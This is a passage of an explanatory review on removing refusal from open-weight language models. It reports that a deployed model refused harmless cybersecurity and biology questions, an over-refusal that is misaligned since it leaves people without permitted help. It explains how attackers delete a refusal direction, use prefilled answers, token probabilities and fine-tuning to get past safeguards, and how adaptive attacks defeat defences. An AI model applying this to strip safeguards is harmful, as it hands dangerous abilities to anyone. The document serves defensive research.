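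Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models that differed in how they had learned to refuse or comply, which makes this test more relevant to refusal. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models allow at most eight components, so a high figure is less informative. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five input attacks, though nine models may be too few to show one.

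### Estimating the worst case before release

Before a model's release, testers can try only some of the prompts that users will later try, so the model may be capable of more harmful behaviour than the testers find. Che and colleagues suggest also testing with tampering, much as engineers design a building for heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

The best evidence for this approach comes from further training on biology papers. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two training attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The researchers then tried an unpublished input attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and training matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of worst-case success made from four attack results, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from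 0.77 with input attacks alone to 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

A tampering test is most informative when the model passes it. If a hosted model lacks a dangerous ability even after further training, users probably can't elicit that ability with prompts. If the retrained model has the ability, the evaluator learns that the knowledge is in the weights, but not that any prompt can elicit it. For most of the unlearning methods, the gap between the best prompt and the best tampering attack was about 20 to 40 points.

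Passing is not a guarantee either, because the estimate is an observed pattern, not a mathematical limit. In the refusal experiment, an unpublished attack that spreads its prompts over several turns often matched or outperformed further training. The results may also depend on the test questions, since tampering success on WMDP only weakly predicted results on a different biology test from the UK institute. All of this evidence comes from variants of one 8-billion-parameter model.

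Tampering with an open-weight model directly tests what its users can do, so the results are useful to an evaluator even if they predict nothing about prompts. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although Meta released the weights of both. Tampering can take little compute. In their experiments, further training took at most 50 steps, while GCG needed at least 5,120 passes through the model.

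Evaluators of open-weight models have good reason to add directional ablation to these tests, since anyone can apply it. They still need the other tests to estimate the worst case. On Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, ablation succeeded less often than suffixes made for each request, so testing with ablation alone would have underestimated how often prompt attacks could succeed.

The test questions matter as much as the attack. WMDP measures whether a model has hazardous knowledge, but its one-letter answer format may not show whether the model would refuse to share that knowledge. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore recommend also asking the same questions in open-ended form.

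## What access does each attack need, and who has it?

Most prompt attacks require only the ability to send text, while deleting the refusal direction requires control of the model's activations or weights. Some kinds of access fall between these, such as seeing token probabilities or paying a provider to train a model further. Only the person who makes the edit needs control of the weights, because others can use the edited model with ordinary prompts once that person publishes or hosts it.

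### Reading a model, changing it and serving it

The term "white-box" covers three abilities that don't always come together. Someone who can read a model's activations can estimate its refusal direction. Someone who can change the activations or weights can delete that direction. Someone who controls the serving system can choose which version of the model runs, which system prompt it receives and whether filters check the text. A person who runs an open-weight model has all three abilities, while a user of a closed chatbot has none.

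Removing refusal by editing activations requires the ability to change them, and also to read them unless someone else has already measured the refusal direction in the same model. A direction from a different model will not work, even if the two models behave identically. A researcher who can only record activations can compute the direction, but the model will go on refusing.

To see why, suppose a developer rotates a model's whole activation space by a matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to match. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes $QW$, and every matrix $R$ that reads from it becomes $RQ^{\top}$. An activation $x$ is now $Qx$, but a component that reads it still receives

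$$(RQ^{\top})(Qx) = R\,(Q^{\top}Q)\,x = Rx$$

Each component therefore computes what it did before, and the model gives the same answer to every prompt. The refusal direction, however, has moved from $r$ to $Qr$. For the toy direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, a quarter turn gives $Qr = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which is at right angles to the original. Deleting the old direction from the rotated model would leave its refusal signal untouched. (The argument assumes that the developer can absorb the learned gains used in normalisation into neighbouring matrices, which many architectures allow.)

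A user therefore can't work out the coordinates of a closed model's refusal direction from the text it produces. Even a user who learned them could not use them, because a prompt can't change the weights. A prompt can weaken the refusal signal, as an adversarial suffix does, but only while that prompt is in the conversation.

The table lists the main levels of access, and what each one adds.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it makes possible |
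|---|---|---|
| Text in a chat window | Anyone | Handwritten prompt attacks and prompts refined by another model |
| Control of the system prompt or the start of the answer | Customers of some programming interfaces | New standing instructions, or an answer that opens with agreement |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some services | Searches guided by small changes in the chance of compliance |
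| A fine-tuning service | Customers of some providers | Further training on examples the customer chooses |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Gradient searches, unrestricted training and deletion of the refusal direction |
| The developer's own systems | Staff, some evaluators and successful intruders | Anything above, depending on what they can reach |

A person's level of access depends on how they reach a model, not only on whether its weights are public. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a company's website can only exchange text with that copy, and would have to download the weights to edit them.

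### Text access and a little more

On a chat website, the provider writes the system prompt, but API customers can often write their own. After seeing personality prompts change success rates, Park and colleagues tested one attack with 15 role prompts of the kind users share. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests with the default setup, and the role prompts changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

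Some interfaces also let customers write the start of the model's answer, which is known as prefilling. The model continues from that text as if it had generated it, so an opening that agrees to the request makes a refusal less likely.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a comparison by Anthropic researchers of attacks at different levels of access on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. The researchers tried each method 50 times in a simulated environment. Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise made it comply 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning, as if it had already decided to go ahead, raised compliance to 92%. Editing the weights to remove refusal raised it to 100%, although with only 50 attempts the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%.

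Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. But Vonk's account suggests that they could try only the cover story on Claude, because Anthropic's interface does not accept prefilled answers and its customers can't edit the weights. The other two attacks therefore failed because customers lack the access those attacks require, so their failure doesn't show how firmly Claude has learned to refuse.

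### Token probabilities and fine-tuning services

If a service reports token probabilities, attacks such as LAA, which Park and colleagues tested, can use them without gradients. The probabilities show progress that is hard to see in the text. Suppose one wording gives an agreeable opening a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 0.4%. The model will almost certainly refuse both. A user who sees only text would expect one agreeable opening in 1,000 answers to the first wording and four in 1,000 to the second, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. With the probabilities, the user can compare the wordings using one query for each.

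A user who can see token probabilities still cannot see or change the model's activations. A provider can also block attacks that rely on these probabilities by no longer reporting them, which does not require retraining the model.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a separate copy of the model on them for that customer to use. The customer chooses the examples, but the training procedure determines how the weights change, so customers can't use the service to subtract a chosen direction.

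Customers may still be able to remove refusals by training. Zhan and colleagues, cited by Arditi and colleagues, did this to GPT-4 in 2023 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but that result is too old to show whether this would work on current services. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, test the trained copy before releasing it and keep its filters in place. A developer can't do any of this when people train its model on their own machines.

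### Do prompts found on open models work on closed ones?

Prompts optimised on one model are less effective on another, even when both models are open. In the HarmBench results that Arditi and colleagues reproduce, a single suffix optimised on Qwen 7B for many requests succeeded against that model 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for suffixes optimised on other models. For Qwen 14B, the figures were 75.5% and 46.0%.

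Results on closed models vary more. Wu and colleagues described transfer to older GPT models as reliable, but only one of the five transfer methods that Luo and Han tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did better than plain requests. Readable prompts can also fail to transfer, as the cover story that usually worked on GLM-5.3 did on Claude.

A prompt that works on an open model is worth trying on a closed one, but it may well fail. Such failures are only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work. On a closed model, though, every attempt passes through the provider's systems. The results for optimised prompts are too old to show how often such prompts would work on the leading closed models of late 2026.

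### What the edit costs someone who has the weights

Arditi and colleagues computed the candidate directions for their edit from just 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used 32 more of each to choose among them. They did not need gradients, so they only had to run the model, which takes much less memory than training it. They also did not need examples of harmful answers, as earlier methods based on further training had.

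Most of the computing goes into choosing a direction. A model with 80 layers and five template tokens after the instruction has 400 candidate directions. Testing each one once on the 64 held-out instructions takes 25,600 short runs, while computing the averages takes 256. Even so, the researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The Anthropic researchers spent far more on GLM-5.3: about 2,200 hours of GPU time, costing roughly $4,400, according to Vonk. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. This test was separate from the one in which the edited model complied every time.

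Model size explains little of the difference in cost. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That makes it less than five times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model, but editing it cost almost 900 times as much. Trial and error probably accounts for much of the rest, because Anthropic estimates that a team that had done this before would need only about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. The $5 figure also covers only one run of a finished method, not the research that led to it.

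For smaller models, the edit can take minutes. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 test, the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, used existing tools to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

Hardware limits who can run the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of GLM-5.3 take up 640 gigabytes. They would fill eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no memory for processing text. Few people own such machines, but anyone with enough money can rent them. For large open-weight models, the practical barrier is therefore mostly cost and some technical skill.

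### Staff, thieves and authorised evaluators

Some employees of a closed model's developer can access its weights, and could in principle make the same edit as a user of an open model if their internal permissions allow it. The developer can grant these permissions separately. A researcher who studies activations does not need to be able to change the model that customers use, and an engineer who deploys models may have no reason to record activations.

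With enough hardware, a thief who copied the weights could study and edit them and run the model without filters. Stealing a copy would not let the thief change the answers that the developer's customers receive, because those come from the developer's own copy. An intruder who could replace the weights on the developer's servers could change those answers. The developer of a closed model therefore needs to protect its weights from alteration as well as copying.

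Authorised evaluators don't always need the weights. The developer can give them text access to a model with its safeguards switched off, which serves much the same purpose as an edit for measuring what the model can do. Vonk notes that CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, tested US models this way when it compared them with GLM-5.3. However, text access doesn't let evaluators test how the model would respond to tampering.

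Developers also give selected customers versions with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer them (Insurance Journal, 2026). It offered the same model without some of the safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to organisations it had approved, about 200 of them according to Claims Journal (2026). These organisations get fewer refusals, but Anthropic keeps the weights and decides who has access.

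### When someone else makes the edit

Only the person who edits the model needs the skill and access to do so. After that person publishes the edited weights, others can download a model that already complies. If a company hosts the edited model, its customers need neither the weights nor the hardware to run it.

A startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to an edited version of GLM-5.3 around the start of September 2026. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company removed the refusals by orthogonalisation and advertises the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Access starts at $20 a month, according to Mills. The company runs the model itself and does not offer the edited weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From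 It* (2026).

The customers of this service have none of the three white-box abilities. The startup has all three, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that it still stops its models from writing descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Mills adds that business customers can get audit logs and set their own rules for redacting answers or referring them to a person. A hosted edited model can therefore have safeguards, but its host and customers choose them, not the original developer.

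The startup also says the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged. Judging by measurements of other edited models, a small loss is more likely than none, and a large loss is possible, because the effect varies by model and by edit.

How much a customer gains depends on the underlying model. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly, did so in 56. Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. CAISI, which has no such interest, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but placed it about four months behind the best US models. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, so its scores can't be compared directly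 with Anthropic's.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security commentator Saxe expected a black market to form around hosted open-weight models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. The Palo Alto company's service shows that selling access to an edited model is technically and commercially feasible, although the company operates openly and so isn't an example of that market.

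Free copies are much more common. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. Uploaders choose these tags themselves. Some "uncensored" models may have lost their refusals through further training, and different uploads may contain the same edit in different file formats. The count is good evidence that such models are easy to find, but it doesn't show how many distinct edits exist or how well they work.

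People who download a model also have to trust whoever uploaded it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program at the end of the model files that could take over Windows computers. They later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack the program. Five models is a tiny share of the total, and a download does not mean that the program ran. But the attack needed no flaw in the model, and a user who tested only whether the model refused would not notice it.

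### What hosts and governments allow

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker observes that a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes. In early October 2026 the company took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another edited version from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

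Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. It may judge models by their stated purpose. That would be easier than testing what each model can do, but Hugging Face could then treat two models with nearly identical weights differently because of their descriptions. An uploader could also avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it evaluated the model's safety with selected security partners. According to Vonk, edited versions appeared online within days of the release. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't limit what users can do with the weights afterwards.

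As of September 2026, no US federal rule required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Gizmodo. The month before, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework under which the largest US developers would give the government new models for a safety check before release, but it exempts open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

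The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must also carry out adversarial tests and reduce systemic risks, whether or not the weights are public. A serious assessment of an open-weight model would have to consider that users can remove its refusals.

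The Act has less hold on the people who remove them. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The edit of GLM-5.3 gives a sense of scale. If each GPU performed $10^{15}$ operations a second without pause, 2,200 hours would amount to

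$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the Commission's threshold would be about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, or more than 400 times as many. Removing refusal is therefore very unlikely to make someone a provider under this rule, because the rule measures computing and the edit needs so little of it. Ordinary criminal laws, such as those against hacking and fraud, still apply to what people do with the edited model.

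### The case for models that don't refuse

Refusals also stop people who have good reasons to ask. Security professionals need to write attacks to test their own systems, and their requests can look the same as a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges in its description of Fable 5's safeguards that many cybersecurity abilities have both harmless and harmful uses. It has set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained that Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

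Hugging Face also turned to an open-weight model to defend itself after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is direct evidence that defenders can need an alternative to closed models, but weaker evidence that they need to remove refusal, since an open-weight model may help with defensive work without any edit.

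Experiments on edited models suggest that the need to remove refusal depends on the task. Carleo and colleagues found that removing it made the largest model they tested useful for producing training data for detection tools. Removing refusal could help little with the defensive tasks that David and Gervais used, because the unedited models refused few of them.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article by 何映辰 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Weidmann is well placed to hear from users but has an interest in presenting the demand as legitimate. Download counts can't show whether it is, because they don't record what people use a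 model for.

The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but objects to how freely they circulate. Woodward told Transformer that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. The objection is weaker for capable groups, who can make the edit at low cost and would lose little if the published copies disappeared. It is stronger for people who lack the skill or patience to make the edit, because a finished model or a monthly subscription removes the last obstacle for them.

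Approved access, like that for Mythos 5, could serve defenders without giving the same model to everyone. But the provider has to decide who qualifies, and a small security firm or independent researcher with a legitimate need may not be on a list of 200 organisations. Saxe complained that defenders could not use Anthropic's most advanced model while attackers could freely use open-weight models that were nearly as good.

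Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of publishing edited models are too small to justify the risks, partly because nobody can take a model back after its release. Arditi, whose work made the edit widely known, told Transformer about feeling "a bit torn". According to 何映辰, Arditi would like research on ways for users to adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all its restrictions.

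## Can a model be built so that its safeguards survive the edit?

Safeguards built so far only partly survive the edit. Several defences keep most of a model's refusals in place after the standard edit, but they often fail on other models, against other edits, or against attackers who know about the defence. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has withstood far more tampering, but it does nothing about harmful requests that need no special knowledge.

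### Training with the refusal direction deleted

Ordinary safety training lets a model base its refusals on one strong signal. Refusal-feature adversarial training deletes that signal while the model trains, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained three models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On harmful requests, they deleted the refusal direction with probability $p$. For one request of each kind, the training loss is

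$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{direction deleted}) - (1-p)\,\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y' \mid x')$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $y$ its refusal, $x'$ the harmless request and $y'$ its answer. The direction moves as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps.

They tested the result on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judges. The table shows the success rate (in percent) of deleting the direction on the original models, models given the same training without the deletion, and models trained with the full method.

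| Model | Original | Same training, no deletion | Full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The middle column shows that extra refusal training can help by itself, as it did on Gemma, but deleting the direction during training adds much more protection. The side effects looked small. Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and it still answered about 97% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On Mistral, that share fell from 92% to 88%. However, Yu and colleagues tested essentially the same attack the models had trained against, and did not adapt it to the defence.

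The training also made prompt attacks less effective. On Llama, the success rate fell from 27% to 13% for GCG suffixes and from 30% to 12% for PAIR. Yu and colleagues had expected this from an earlier experiment with four kinds of successful attack prompt. When they restored the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had examined only a single suffix, so this is broader evidence that prompt attacks depend on weakening the refusal direction. Some GCG prompts still worked on the defended Llama model, often by getting it to switch to another language or to slang.

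Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) report less favourable results in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, which tested a published Llama 3 8B model with this defence. Standard ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of requests, but an automated search over weight edits succeeded on 85.3%, close to the 88.7% for the undefended model. The defended model also answered only 60% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Yu and colleagues may have found a much higher share partly because their training data included 150 prompts from the same collection.

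Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied the method with its published settings to Qwen 2.5 7B, a model that Yu and colleagues had not used. After standard ablation, the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 with the defence and 0.80 without it. Settings that work on one model may therefore do little for another.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a method that computes the refusal direction once, before training, and deletes it at random. Its developers had tried updating the direction during training but found this too unstable. According to Young, the method cut attack success by about 95%. But an attacker would estimate a new direction from the finished model, so the defence has to hold for directions other than the one used in training.

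Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead simulate the whole weight edit during training and penalise harmful answers from the edited copy. This lowered the edit's success rate on Gemma 3 1B from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none. They count the attack as successful on a request if any of many attempts works, so their success rates are higher than a single edit's would be.

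### Teaching the model to explain its refusals

Most chat models refuse in a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one easily found direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. They trained three small models on these refusals and 5,711 harmless examples, aiming to spread the refusal signal over many tokens and directions.

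They then estimated a new direction from each trained model and deleted it from the weights. They chose the candidate direction that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that the models refused before and after the edit.

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Extended refusals, before | Extended refusals, after |
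|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The edit reduced refusal by about 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by at most 9.1 in the defended ones. Before any edit, the extra training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The edit did more damage to the defended models than to the ordinary ones. The defended Llama model, for example, lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and 11% of its answers became incoherent. An attacker would therefore have to accept a worse model, which is a modest form of protection.

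Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They also compared the defended models with the originals, not with models that had the same amount of training on short refusals, so the length of the refusals may not explain the whole effect. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave only the neutral overview could have counted as refusing.

To check the mechanism, the study measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The edit shrank this distance by 38% in the ordinary Qwen 1.5B and by 13% in the defended one, so the defended model kept more of the distinction, although the distance doesn't show how many directions carry it. The attacker re-estimated the direction but still deleted only one, so the study can't show how the defence would fare if an attacker deleted several directions or used an optimisation-based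 edit.

### Misleading the attacker's estimate

A defender can also leave refusal alone and corrupt the measurement that the edit depends on. Muhamed and colleagues do this by rewriting a few little-used neurons in the MLP layers. Each of these neurons reads the strength $a$ of the refusal signal and writes a decoy, a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The size of the decoy is

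$$s\,\beta\,a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The decoy stays small when $a$ is negative and grows roughly with $a^2$ when $a$ is large and positive. Harmful prompts therefore produce much larger decoys than harmless ones.

Suppose the refusal signal averages 6 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, and the decoy is exactly $a^2$, the square of the refusal signal. With refusal as the first coordinate and the decoy as the second, the averages are $(6, 36)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their difference is $(5, 35)$, or about $(0.14, 0.99)$ when scaled to length one, so the attacker's estimate points almost entirely along the decoy. If a later layer writes a refusal signal of $(5, 0)$, deleting the estimated direction leaves $(4.9, -0.7)$, which keeps 98% of the refusal signal.

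But misdirection alone is not enough. At the layer where the attacker takes the averages, deletion still makes the two averages equal, at $(0.84, -0.12)$. Removing a large decoy along a slightly tilted direction also removes the refusal signal. This may be why random decoys lowered the success rate of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore optimised the decoys against a simulated attack, which lowered the rate to 1.8%.

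The process takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with hours for the trained defences. The defended Llama model lost 1.3 points on MMLU, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Standard ablation also succeeded less than 10% of the time on five other model families. The defence helped less against PAIR, which still succeeded on more than a third of requests, because PAIR's prompts change the meaning of the request.

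Muhamed and colleagues also tested stronger attacks than most earlier studies of defences had. One was the automated search over weight edits. Another adapted to the defence by repeating the estimate on the defended model for up to eight rounds. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. Circuit breakers and RepBend are training methods that change how a model represents harmful content. The decoy figure for the adapted attack comes from a version of the defence with more varied decoys.

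| Defence | Harmless prompts answered | Standard ablation | Automated search | Adapted attack, worst round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | – |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 60.4 | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoy directions | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

All four defences appear to work when tested only against standard ablation, but the adapted attack succeeded on more than half the requests against each of them. It also made the models' answers worse. After eight rounds, the model with decoys scored 5.8 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 7.9 for the undefended original.

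Varied decoys protect better than a single decoy against an attacker who deletes several directions, but worse against one who deletes a single direction. If the defender spreads a fixed total strength $B$ evenly over $k$ independent directions, each decoy has strength $B/\sqrt{k}$, so four decoys are each half as strong as a single one.

The defence also depends on the attacker not having the original model. Adding decoys after a model's release achieves little, because people can edit the copies they already have. The same limit applies to the method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), which disguises the refusal direction in the activations before a model's first release. The paper reports a minimal loss of ability on Llama 3 8B and a moderate loss on Gemma 2 9B.

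### When a defence works by damaging the model

A broken model gives few harmful answers, so a low attack success rate can make a bad defence look good. To avoid this, Brugere and colleagues give each defence a combined score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \text{share of MMLU score kept}$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. On Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal aliases lowered the average harm over five attacks from 0.50 to 0.06, but only 53% of the defended model's answers were direct, and it kept 85% of its MMLU score. It therefore scored about $0.94 \times 0.53 \times 0.85 = 0.42$, below the undefended model's 0.47. The defence's results also varied widely between training runs.

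Brugere and colleagues tested six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each defence scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight, and refusal-feature adversarial training did so on five. Circuit breakers, which had nearly eliminated the effect of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B, made almost no difference on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Their own defence, INSEP, trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. For each layer, they measure how well the direction separates the two groups:

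$$\frac{(\text{harmful average} - \text{harmless average})^2}{\text{harmful variance} + \text{harmless variance}}$$

If the averages are 6 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separation is 12.5. Training that moves the averages to 4 and 3 reduces it to 0.5. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its helpful answers, so refusal then has to depend on something that a difference of averages doesn't reveal.

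INSEP had the highest average score over the eight models, 0.80 compared with 0.56 for the next best method and 0.47 without a defence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP reduced average harm from 0.80 to 0.05 under standard ablation and from 0.85 to 0.17 under an automated search. The model's MMLU score did not fall, and over-refusal rose from 5% to 6%.

The comparison favours INSEP in some ways. One of the five attacks supplies an agreeable opening for the answer, and only INSEP trains the model against it. All the defences ran with default settings. When Brugere and colleagues tuned some of them, most scored higher, by up to 0.32, although none caught up with INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts used to estimate the direction also overlapped heavily with INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model or one who trains the model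 further.

Young warns that any defence that interferes with estimating a direction may lose value as attackers turn to edits that don't estimate one. Young also describes an approach that accepts that attackers will remove refusal, but trains the model so that most of its answers to hazardous requests are false once they do.

### Training against further training

Further training can also remove refusals, and tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. During each training step, the developer simulates several steps of an attacker's retraining, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to make the attack less effective:

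$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

The second term preserves ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The aim is a model that ordinary retraining doesn't easily make harmful again.

A model that resists retraining can still be vulnerable to other edits. Kuo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B models with defences against fine-tuning still gave harmful answers to 79% to 98% of requests under a repeated search, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Tamper-resistant training did better in another of their experiments, which used a different judge. The attack succeeded on 26% to 62% of requests, depending on the list, compared with 85% to 97% without the defence. For one of the lists, however, the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another.

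The defended model's MMLU score fell from 68 to 47, so part of its apparent resistance may come from being less able to answer any question. The protection is limited even against retraining. *Deep Ignorance* reviews earlier tamper-resistant methods and concludes that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps.

### Removing the knowledge instead of protecting the refusal

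The defences above mostly try to preserve the model's refusals, and if they fail, all of its knowledge becomes available. One alternative, unlearning, tries to make the model unable to help by suppressing knowledge it already has, but Che and colleagues often recovered much of that knowledge with very little further training.

*Deep Ignorance* instead kept the knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers made a list of terms related to biological threats and removed any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining text. In one version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

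The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

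These attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, so an attacker with more computing power could go further. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information.

The study did not test deleting the refusal direction, because its models had no chat training and so had no trained refusals to remove. But the edit adds no knowledge, so it should not by itself restore facts that a model never learned.

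Filtered models could still use a scientific abstract containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. A model that can search the web might find such text itself, although a person with the same search tool could read it too. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defenses tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

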